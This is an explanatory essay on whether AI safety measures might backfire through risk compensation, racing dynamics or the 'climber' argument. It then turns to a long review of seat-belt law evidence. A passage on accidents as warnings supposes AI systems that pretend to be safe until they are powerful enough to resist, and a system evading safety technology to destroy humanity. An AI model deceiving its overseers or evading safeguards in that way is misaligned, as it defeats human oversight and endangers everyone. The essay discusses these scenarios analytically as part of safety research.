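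Some races may lack the limit that the first premise describes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, when there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Safety research could hardly cause such firms to deploy AGI, because they would deploy it anyway.

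Developers also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk. If research fixes the obvious failures of today's systems but not the hidden dangers of later ones, a developer may think a system is safe when it is not. Better tests can instead reveal a danger the developer had missed. The argument that safety research does net harm is therefore much more plausible for research that makes systems look safe than for research that measures how dangerous they are.

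### When only careful companies adopt safety measures

Some critics worry less about how careful companies respond to safety research than about what happens to them in the market. They argue as follows:

1. Without regulation, careful companies adopt new safety measures and reckless ones do not.
2. These measures slow down the companies that adopt them.
3. A company that falls behind tends to fall further behind, because more capable AI attracts more investment and helps to build its successors.
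4. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

More safety research would then make a reckless company more likely to end up in the lead. The proposed remedy is usually regulation that requires every company to adopt the safety measures, rather than an end to the research.

How much harm this could do depends on how far the careful company falls behind. Suppose that two companies are equally likely to win the race and that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if the reckless company wins and 10% if the careful one does, or 15% overall. A new measure halves the careful company's risk to 5%. If it also lowers that company's chance of winning from 50% to 33%, the overall risk remains 15%. But if the careful company's risk was only 2% and the measure halves it to 1%, a fall from 50% to about 47% is enough to cancel the benefit. Extra precautions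 are most likely to increase the overall risk when the company taking them is already much safer than its rivals.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because safety measures differ greatly in cost. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax" and point out that it can be small or even negative. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that performs well but is unsafe. A measure that improves the product would not leave careful companies behind, and reckless companies would have a reason to adopt it too. However, it might also encourage all of them to build more capable systems, which is the response in the safety-performance models. This objection therefore applies best to costly precautions, and the other to techniques that make powerful systems cheaper to control.

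Helping the more careful developer can also increase the danger. Jensen and colleagues calculated the effect of subsidising one developer's computing power. The subsidy usually made a disaster less likely if that developer took safety much more seriously than its competitors, but often made one more likely if it took safety only somewhat more seriously. A very large subsidy made a disaster less likely in either case, because the developer could win easily and still spend heavily on safety.

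The first premise also assumes that careful companies will stick to measures that put them at a disadvantage. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, shows why they might not. In this model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore reduces its chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it relaxes its restrictions too. All players end up at the same level of restriction, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are possible. Measures that only careful companies would want therefore make no lasting difference in this model, which in Hirschman's terms is futility rather than perversity.

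### How the number of rivals changes the result

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads each to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

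Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. The effect reverses above a critical number of firms, which is also the number above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris reports that policies such as limits on computing power can therefore be unhelpful in a market with few competitors. A regulator who observed the effect of extra resources in one market also could not assume it would be the same in another.

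Polborn, who also worked on this model, had reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals a year earlier. In the 2025 model, recklessness is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join. The incentive to loosen restrictions contains the factor (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide a contest among many. The 2026 result depends on firms sharing out a fixed pool of resources and spending more of it on speed. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, and neither model can show which assumptions describe the AI industry better.

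A model can show that safety work could backfire and under what conditions, but estimating the size of the effect requires numbers from outside the model. Gan adds such numbers to a model of a race between three laboratories, assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race at full speed. Requiring each laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, instead of 5%, lowers that chance to 54%. A shared limit on how much each may spend on making its AI more capable lowers it to 4%. In this model, then, more safety research reduces the risk even though the race continues, but slowing the race reduces it much more.

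Gan presents the figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that competing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then works out how strongly the competition must reward speed for them to do so. If the period of rapid progress lasts less than about 13 months, instead of the 18 that Gan assumes, no reward for speed is consistent with the rest of the model. The figures are useful for comparing policies within the scenario, but they are not evidence of how real laboratories would respond to a safety advance.

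### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a race for money and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied split the prize.

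A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the game. The probability of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing their earnings.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but the averages in the two groups were almost identical. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

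Lowering the maximum risk resembles a safety advance, so these results bear on risk compensation even though the experiment had a different purpose. Players would have had to choose Unsafe one and a half times as often to cancel the benefit of a cut from 90% to 60%. They chose it about equally often in both groups, so they kept roughly the whole benefit. The researchers added the 10% group later to see whether behaviour would differ more at a low risk. People in that group seemed to choose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant from the second round on. Full compensation was almost impossible in that group, because even a player who always chose Unsafe had only a 10% chance of losing everything, and players in the other groups chose Unsafe often enough to face a higher risk than that.

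The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe next. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns do not establish causation.

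Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. Players also risked only their own earnings. In the models where competition makes safety work backfire, a catastrophe hurts everyone, and each developer ignores part of the harm it may do to others. A closer test would let one player's Unsafe choices wipe out both players' earnings, then lower the chance of that happening and measure how much more often players choose Unsafe.

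## The argument that AI safety measures only make the eventual failure worse

In the race and deployment models, safer technology does harm only if developers respond by taking more risk. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe how safety measures could backfire even if no developer responds to them. This requires only that AI keep growing more powerful and be bound to fail at some point.

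The argument starts with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she fell now, she would break a few bones. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, and a fall from there could kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
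3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The conclusion follows from the premises. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure (premise 3), so we should expect them to make the world worse (premise 2), so nobody should adopt them (premise 4). The first premise guarantees that a first failure occurs. Without it, the argument would leave out the futures in which the safety measures work, because the third premise covers only those in which AI fails.

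The fourth premise has exceptions, such as keeping a promise that will turn out badly, but Cappelen and colleagues think it would be "a bit desperate" to rest a reply on them. The argument depends more on the second premise than it seems to. In the careful version, this premise is that ranking actions by the expected power of AI at first failure also ranks them by how badly things go overall. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether this assumed the conclusion. It doesn't quite, because the argument also needs the third premise, but anyone who thinks that safety measures do good overall already has a reason to doubt either the second premise or the third.

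The argument applies only where postponing a failure makes it worse, as when putting out small forest fires lets fuel build up for a large one. It does not apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, locking the front door or using checklists to maintain aircraft. Sterilising a scalpel or locking a door does not make a later failure worse. Cappelen and colleagues concede that checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes, whose crashes kill more people, but they think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this. They would worry more about a vehicle that carried millions of people.

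### When failure is likely but not certain

Suppose that without safety measures there is a 90% chance of an AI failure that kills 20,000 people, so expected deaths are 18,000. With safety measures, a failure would come later, when AI is more powerful, and would kill 30,000. If failure is still 90% likely, the measures raise expected deaths to 27,000. If they cut the chance of failure to 30%, expected deaths fall to 9,000. The measures lower expected deaths only if they cut the chance of failure below 60%.

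In general, let p₀ and H₀ be the chance of failure and the number of deaths it causes without safety measures, and p₁ and H₁ the same quantities with them. The measures do net harm when

p₁ × H₁ > p₀ × H₀

The break-even chance of failure falls quickly as the later failure gets worse.

| Deaths if AI fails later | Chance of failure at which the measures break even |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
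| 1 million | 1.8% |
| 8 billion | About 1 in 440,000 |

If refusing safety measures replaced the risk of human extinction with a risk of 20,000 deaths, then only nearly perfect measures would be worth having. But the calculation assumes that nothing worse follows the early failure, which would be true only if the failure stopped people from building more powerful systems.

This problem is hard to avoid however failure is defined. If it means an event that kills 10,000 people, it may well happen at some point, but it need not be the last or the worst. If it means the destruction of humanity, nothing can follow it, but it is far from certain. Two of the three philosophers also worked on *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne), which lists four ways humanity might survive. Scientists might be unable to build extremely powerful AI, or governments might ban it. If somebody does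 build it, the systems might have no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable those that do. In the paper's illustrative calculations, if each of these has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. Even if each has only a 10% chance, it is about 66%.

Defining failure as extinction also weakens the second premise, because every failure would then be equally bad. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that AI might do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people forever.

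### Whether safety can improve faster than danger grows

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Showing that safety measures make disasters rarer isn't enough, because a rarer disaster is likely to come later, when AI is more powerful.

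Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this. The first is "bottlenecking". A safeguard's reliability is limited because it depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power. The second is the "perfection barrier". Safety requires precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. They compare this to darts, where hitting a target a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as hard. The third is "equilibrium fluctuation". Powerful AI could help to make AI safer, but progress in safety and in danger will be uneven. Even if Superman is usually stronger than Lex Luthor, disaster comes the first time he isn't, and it will be worse the more powerful both have become.

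Even if every safeguard is imperfect, failure isn't inevitable as long as the annual risk falls fast enough. A constant 1% chance of failure each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century and near certainty over a thousand years. If the annual chance instead halves every ten years, the chance of ever failing is only about 18%. However, if the damage from a failure also doubles every ten years, each decade adds about as much expected harm as the one before, and the risk has to fall even faster for total expected harm to level off. The number of deaths can't double forever, because starting from 10,000, it would reach the whole of humanity after about 20 doublings.

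Bottlenecks are also less of a problem when there are several safeguards. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred and their failures are independent, all three will fail only one time in a million. In practice the failures often won't be independent, since one mistaken assumption or one clever AI system might defeat all three.

The perfection barrier depends on only a narrow range of AI behaviour being safe, which is disputed. *AI Survival Stories* argues that AI systems only need to lack the goal of destroying humanity for it to survive, and don't need to be morally perfect. It also gives reasons why even this may be hard to achieve, for example because AI systems might compete with people for scarce resources. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that these reasons do not show that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humans.

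In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) answered that they had not tried to prove that alignment, meaning giving AI goals compatible with human survival, would fail. They had only meant to give reasons for a lower estimate of its chance of success. That is a fair defence of their estimates, but the climber argument assumes that failure is certain, and their reasons fall well short of establishing that.

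### Making the failure less harmful

One reply to this argument is mitigation, which means reducing the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, like putting a net under a climber. People who favour this reply accept that AI will fail but deny that a later failure must be worse.

Cappelen and colleagues object that undoing damage is even harder than preventing it. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripple takes very precise work, and nothing can bring back the dead. This is a good reason not to rely on mitigation against extinction. For smaller disasters, though, mitigation can be far from perfect and still be enough. If a later failure would otherwise be twice as harmful as an early one, preventing more than half of its harm would make it less harmful than the early failure.

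They also argue that mitigation could do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 then causes 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average year is still 10, but the average damage is 125 units. Spreading out the possible dates raises the average damage only if damage grows at an increasing rate. If its growth slows over time, the average falls.

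*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives other reasons to doubt that more powerful AI must fail more harmfully. A system's capability affects the harm it does only through how people deploy it and whether their safeguards work. Limiting who can use a system and what it is allowed to do may reduce the danger without making the system less capable, and greater capability may also strengthen the safeguards.

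Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures escape their argument in this way. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so her expected injury might be smaller even though she would fall from higher up. Tools that let people detect and interrupt an AI system's harmful actions might have a similar effect. They would prevent some failures and cut others short, so a critic would have to show that they add more expected harm by making the eventual failure worse than they prevent.

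### The first failure and the total harm

Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but think the total outcome matters more. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and finally a city of 400,000. Someone can save the village but not the town or the city.

| | Deaths in the first attack | Total deaths |
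|---|---|---|
| Village not saved | 2,000 | 432,000 |
| Village saved | 30,000 | 430,000 |

Saving the village makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but 2,000 fewer people die in total. The second premise is false here, because the action that makes the first disaster worse leads to the better overall result. Likewise, if an AI catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, it makes sense to prevent the smaller disasters before it.

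Cappelen and colleagues answer that we can't be certain a catastrophe is coming. An extremely powerful AI might ignore humanity, as people mostly ignore ants. Real disasters may also affect one another. If the village's destruction led the town to improve its defences, it might save more people than it killed. For that to happen, the town's chance of escaping would have to rise by only about 7 percentage points. They add that preventing smaller disasters could bring the final one forward, because AI that seems safe attracts more investment. These are good reasons to doubt the holist's conclusion, but the first also casts doubt on the certainty of failure that Cappelen and colleagues' own argument requires.

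Other holists argue that a more serious first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. This reply works only if each climb is independent of the others. If the climber quits or buys a rope because of a broken ankle, the first fall affects every later climb. Still others hold that the benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases, would outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to rely on, since the same systems could create new diseases.

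### Accidents as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* develops the idea that an early disaster might prevent a later one. In its main example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development. A more powerful system evades the same technology in 2040 and destroys humanity.

Suppose an early failure would kill 20,000 people and a later one a million, and that both will happen unless something prevents them. Let s be the chance that the early failure would lead to a ban that prevents the later one. Without safety measures, expected deaths are

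20,000 + (1 − s) × 1,000,000

If the measures prevent only the early failure, as in the example, a million people die later. The measures then do net harm if s is above 2%. But if they also halve the chance of the later failure, they do net harm only if s is above 52%. So the result depends heavily on whether today's safety work will still help against much more powerful systems.

History gives only a rough idea of s. *AI Survival Stories* notes that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made it harder to build reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. The paper also notes that none of these reactions has lasted close to the thousands of years that a ban on dangerous AI might have to last.

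Replying in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. A company could describe a small accident as a technical fault that it can fix, while one that nearly wiped out humanity might come too late. There may also be no warning if dangerous systems pretend to be safe until they are powerful enough to stop. In that case too, the objection to safety measures would fail, because they would have no warning to hide.

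Sterri and Skjelbred also question whether it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI to build support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they had not proposed causing or allowing accidents, only working harder to turn those that do happen into effective policy. *AI Survival Stories* denies that its argument implies that people should not prevent a given accident. Letting one happen might barely change the chance of a ban but would certainly harm its victims. This conclusion is much weaker than the climber argument's.

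### Pausing development

The third premise does not hold for every safety measure. Another LessWrong commenter objected that the climber example fits very poorly with the main measure many safety advocates want, a pause or halt in AI development. A halt is more like persuading the climber to stop where she is than giving her chalk. It could delay or prevent a failure without making AI more powerful in the meantime.

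This limits the argument but does not refute it. The journal version, published in July 2025, concerns "certain AI safety measures", and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. A temporary pause is harder to justify on this view, because developers who use the time to make their methods safer and then resume may build more powerful AI before the first failure. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore prefer a permanent halt to a pause for safety research.

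A researcher in the same discussion accepted that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods, but added that people seem to be rushing ahead even without promising ones. If developers will build equally powerful systems without safety measures, withholding the measures achieves nothing. However, safety measures could still delay the first failure, and the system would be more powerful by then because time had passed. Whether that delay does harm depends on whether an earlier failure would have stopped developers from going further.

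### Indirect effects without end

When a critic objects to safety work because of one indirect effect, a defender can point to another. Preventing an accident saves lives but may also remove a warning. However, Sterri and Skjelbred note that preventing minor accidents provides insight into how to prevent catastrophic ones. The critic can respond that a good safety record attracts investment and so speeds up dangerous development, and the defender can reply that some of this money will pay for better safeguards.

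Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls a series of arguments that keep reversing the conclusion a "deliberation ladder" and gives the example of nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering. We should fund it because it could have great benefits, but it could also produce terrible weapons, so we should not. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible ones will develop it, so we should fund it after all. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare. Yet perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins, and a project that begins earlier will take longer, which leaves more time. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to think that the arguments we have found are the only ones that matter.

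A measure that saves lives directly still does net good after a long chain of indirect effects if each effect is smaller than the one before. Suppose a measure directly saves 100 lives, its first indirect effect loses 50, the next saves 25, and so on. The total settles at about 67 lives saved and never falls below 50, however many steps are added. But if each effect is 50% larger than the last, the total goes from 100 lives saved to 50 lost, then to 175 saved, then to about 163 lost. Arguments about AI and pandemics are prone to this second pattern because a later step may be less likely to happen but affect far more lives.

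*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of unknown effect. An example of the first is helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and one of those children might have a descendant who becomes a murderous dictator. But not helping her could just as easily have the same result. Both possibilities are equally plausible, so they cancel when you work out the expected value of helping, and you can decide based on the effects you can foresee.

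Even so, the actual effects need not cancel. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, the total good and total harm will typically differ by around 100 units. But the net effect is as likely to be good as bad, so it gives no reason to help or not to help.

In the harder cases, which Greaves calls "complex", there are specific reasons to think that one choice will have better indirect effects, other specific reasons to think that it will have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her example is donating money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger one. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is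 no reason to assume that they balance.

This distinction answers some objections to AI safety work. The mere possibility that someone saved from an accident will go on to build a catastrophic system is cancelled out by the possibility that they will prevent one. The argument about lost warnings does not cancel out, because it describes a specific way in which preventing accidents could make a ban less likely. Learning from small problems also helps through a specific mechanism, so the dispute is a complex one, and resolving it requires estimating how large each effect is.

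Greaves suggests that in complex cases it may be rational to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Some probabilities in the range may then favour acting and others not acting, so neither conclusion is robust. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Still, Greaves points out that decisions about going to war, raising taxes or having a child have the same structure, and most people manage to make them. Stopping safety work would also have indirect effects, both good and bad, so uncertainty about them is no more a reason to stop than to continue.

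## Accident statistics and the dispute over seat belts

Road deaths are frequent and police record nearly all of them, so researchers can measure the side effects of car safety measures, while they can still only guess at those of AI safety measures. Even for cars, it took decades to do this well, because many things besides seat belts change the number of deaths, and everyone in the dispute had to estimate how many people would have died without the belts.

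### Peltzman's projection

The first US safety standards for new cars date from 1966. Engineering studies implied that without the new equipment, about 20% more people would have died on American roads each year. Peltzman tested this by building a statistical model of the death rate in the years before the standards, based on factors such as income, speed, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers. He then used the model to estimate how many people would have died in later years without the standards, and the estimate was about the same as the actual number of deaths.

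In Peltzman and Strong's interview, Peltzman recalls that a research assistant analysed the data and found no benefit from the standards, and that they looked for an explanation afterwards. They concluded that the standards had caused more accidents but made them less harmful. National figures fitted this account, since fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than projected. Peltzman's comparison of individual states did not show the same pattern. In a separate monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman more cautiously called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

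In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, the injury researcher Leon Robertson criticized Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and argued that figures Peltzman had left out showed the standards were effective. Peltzman had counted motorcyclists, along with pedestrians and cyclists, as people outside the car, and motorcycles were becoming much more popular at the time. More motorcyclists would therefore have died even if every car driver had stayed just as careful.

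Peltzman replied in the same journal, but other economists reanalysed the figures and got different results. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some compensation, but much less than the engineering benefit. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

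A projection like this could not settle the matter, because a small error in the trend grows every year. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the standards, a projection that drifts too low by 2.6% a year hides the entire benefit within seven years. A model could easily be wrong by that much. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average fall in the US death rate between 1920 and 2010 at 3% a year. If the fall would have nearly stopped without the standards, a model that assumed it would continue would make an error of about this size. An error in the other direction would make useless standards appear to have saved thousands of people. With one country and one starting date, nobody could check which error, if any, Peltzman had made.

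### Comparing countries

By the late 1970s many countries had required drivers to wear seat belts and others had not, so researchers could compare them. John Adams, a geographer at University College London, examined 18 countries that together had more than 80% of the world's cars. In most of them, road deaths fell substantially after the oil crisis of 1973. In *The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (1982), Adams reported that deaths fell further in the countries without belt laws, and suggested that protecting drivers from the consequences of bad driving encourages it.

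An event that affected every country equally would not distort this comparison, but the oil crisis affected countries differently. The United States, for example, cut its national speed limit to 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel. It had no belt laws at the time, so any lives the lower limit saved made belt laws look worse. Adams also compared countries with and without laws, rather than people with and without belts, and a law that drivers ignore can neither protect them nor make them reckless.

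The British government was then preparing its own belt law, and Adams's work worried officials enough that they commissioned a critique from J. E. Isles. Isles looked at eight of the European countries and, in a report dated April 1981, agreed with Adams that the laws had not detectably changed death rates. According to Adams, in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report*, the department did not publish the report, and the transport secretary did not mention it when Parliament debated the law that July. Instead, the minister called Adams's hypothesis dubious and unproven. In October another member asked for a study of accident trends in countries with belt laws. According to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, the government replied that it had already studied experience abroad and that further work would add little. *New Scientist* disclosed the report in February 1985,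 two years after the law took effect.

The government should have published the Isles report, but it was weaker evidence against belts than Adams took it to be. Isles failed to detect a change but did not show that there was none. A law that cut occupant deaths by a tenth would be hard to detect while fuel prices, speed limits and traffic were all changing. Adams maintains that no country with a belt law can demonstrate that the law has saved lives. That was a reasonable claim about comparisons of national totals in the 1970s, but for the same reason those comparisons could not demonstrate harm either.

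### Britain's law of 1983

The British law, which came into force on 31 January 1983 for a three-year trial, covered drivers and front-seat passengers in cars and light vans. People obeyed it almost at once. Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, quotes official surveys in which belt use rose from about 50% to 97% on motorways, and from 25–30% to 90% on minor roads in towns. Such a large and sudden change is much easier to study than a gradual one.

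The government asked two statisticians at the London School of Economics, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent assessment. According to Hansard (1985), it was to include the possible effects on cyclists and pedestrians. The academic version, *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986), analysed monthly casualties with a model that separates any sudden shift when the law began from the underlying trend and seasonal variation. Blakemore gives their results for people killed or seriously injured.

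| Road users | Did the law cover them? | Change in number killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | Yes | −23% |
| Front-seat car passengers | Yes | About −30% |
| Van drivers | Yes | −20% |
| Van passengers | Yes | −22% |
| Rear-seat car passengers | No | +3%, not significant |
| Pedestrians | No | −0.5%, not significant |
| Cyclists | No | +5%, not significant |

The law did not protect the last three groups, so they provide a test of compensation. Rear passengers are especially useful because they were in the same cars as the people in front. Their injuries did not change by more than chance could explain, while injuries to people in the front fell by a fifth or more.

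Serious injuries greatly outnumber deaths, however, so these figures are weak evidence about deaths alone. Cohen and Einav list Harvey and Durbin among the studies that found a significant rise in deaths outside the car. Adams, in *Seat belts*, makes a similar point with a ratio. In 1982, 0.81 pedestrians and cyclists died for every car occupant who did. The ratio rose to 1.00 in 1983 and stayed at or above 0.81 until 1989. Adams blames the belt law for the deaths of pedestrians and cyclists in all the years since. But the ratio cannot show whether belts endangered people outside the car or only saved people inside it. It would also have risen to 1.00 if pedestrian and cyclist deaths had stayed the same and occupant deaths had fallen by 19%, which is close to what happened.

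Two other changes complicate the British evidence. Learner motorcyclists lost access to more powerful machines the day after the belt law began, and in May 1983 the police began to use breath tests as evidence against drunk drivers. In *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data*, Broughton (1990), who worked at the government's road research laboratory, separated the effects of the three measures by comparing accidents between 10 pm and 4 am, when drunk driving is most common, with those during the rest of the day. He also had data up to 1988 and allowed the underlying trend to bend rather than assuming a straight line.

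Broughton estimated that the seat belt law prevented 372 deaths among all road users in its first year. The 90% confidence interval includes zero, running from 45 additional deaths to 755 fewer. For deaths and serious injuries together, the estimate is 6,120 fewer, and the interval of 2,750 to 9,260 fewer excludes zero.

A 1985 official report found that pedestrian casualties rose by 4–7% after the law. Broughton attributed this to the report's use of a straight-line trend and found no significant increase without it. Daytime pedestrian deaths were 5% (82 people) higher, but daytime deaths and serious injuries together were 3% lower, and it is hard to see how more reckless driving could cause both. Broughton concluded that researchers could now discount the risk compensation hypothesis.

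The interval for the change in daytime pedestrian deaths runs from a fall of 3% to a rise of 15%, so a modest increase is quite possible. Net harm is much less plausible, because Broughton's figures suggest that belts saved roughly 450 car occupants in the first year. A 15% rise would have killed about 250 more pedestrians in the daytime, cancelling a little over half of that gain.

The law's promoters forecast, and later claimed, more lives saved than Broughton estimated. In Hansard (1980), the transport minister forecast 1,000 fewer deaths a year if everyone wore a belt and 650 if three quarters did. Surveys in October 1983 found that 95% of car occupants wore belts. At that rate, the forecast implies about 930 fewer deaths a year, which is two and a half times Broughton's estimate and above the top of the interval. Adams (2009), in *Seat belts*, notes that the Royal Society for the Prevention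 of Accidents credited the law with saving 60,000 lives over 25 years, or 2,400 a year, more than three times the highest figure in Broughton's interval for the first year. Parliament made the law permanent in January 1986 by a large majority.

### American states with laws from different years

Britain had only one belt law, so researchers could mistake the effects of other events in early 1983 for the effects of the law. In the United States they had dozens of laws to study. New York's took effect in December 1984, and by the end of 1995 every state except New Hampshire had one.

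Suppose occupant deaths fall by 10% in a state that passes a seat belt law and by 4% over the same years in a state that does not. The 4% presumably reflects things that affected both states, such as safer cars or a recession, so researchers attribute only about 6 percentage points to the law. They can repeat this comparison across the fifty states, and because the laws took effect on many different dates, no single national event could coincide with all of them.

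The laws also differed in strength. Some let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), while others let them fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason (secondary enforcement).

Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan's *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States* (1988) examined monthly deaths from 1976 to mid-1986 in the first eight states to pass seat belt laws. It compared front-seat deaths with deaths among rear-seat passengers and people outside the car, and with front-seat deaths in states that had no law. Cohen and Einav report that the study found a significant fall in occupant deaths.

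The economists William Evans and John Graham extended the comparison to all fifty states in 1991. They found that deaths inside cars fell by about as much as engineers would have predicted. They also found what they considered weak evidence of more deaths among certain groups outside the car. This increase was small compared with the lives saved, but they warned that drivers might need several more years to adjust fully to the belts.

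Some researchers still found that belts did harm. Cohen and Einav mention a study of New Jersey in which accidents became less deadly but more frequent after the state's belt law. They also mention several studies in which places or years with more belt use had at least as many deaths. Garbacz, who had found little compensation in 1985, wrote three of these.

Cohen and Einav's study, published in 2003, shows how such results can arise. They used surveys of belt use in each state between 1983 and 1997. In a simple comparison, states with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, as would be expected if belts did net harm. But people have more reason to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so the danger may cause the belt use. When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself over time, higher belt use was associated with fewer occupant deaths and was no longer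 associated with more deaths outside cars.

Even within a state, people might buckle up because the roads have become more dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. This method works only if states did not pass the laws in response to rising deaths, and they found no sign that states had done so. The timing seems to have depended mostly on politics, such as whether a legislature was busy with gun control. With this method, the estimated benefit to occupants nearly doubled, and the effect on people outside the car was too small to distinguish from zero. The same was true of the effect on pedestrians alone, and of the effect on the number of accidents in 17 states that had such data.

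Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and added the years up to 2019, during which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. The usual method partly compares states that have just passed a law with states that passed one earlier. If a law takes years to reach its full effect, deaths in the earlier states are still falling because of it, and the new law looks less effective than it is. Anderson and colleagues therefore also used a newer method that compares states that passed a law only with states that never had that type of law.

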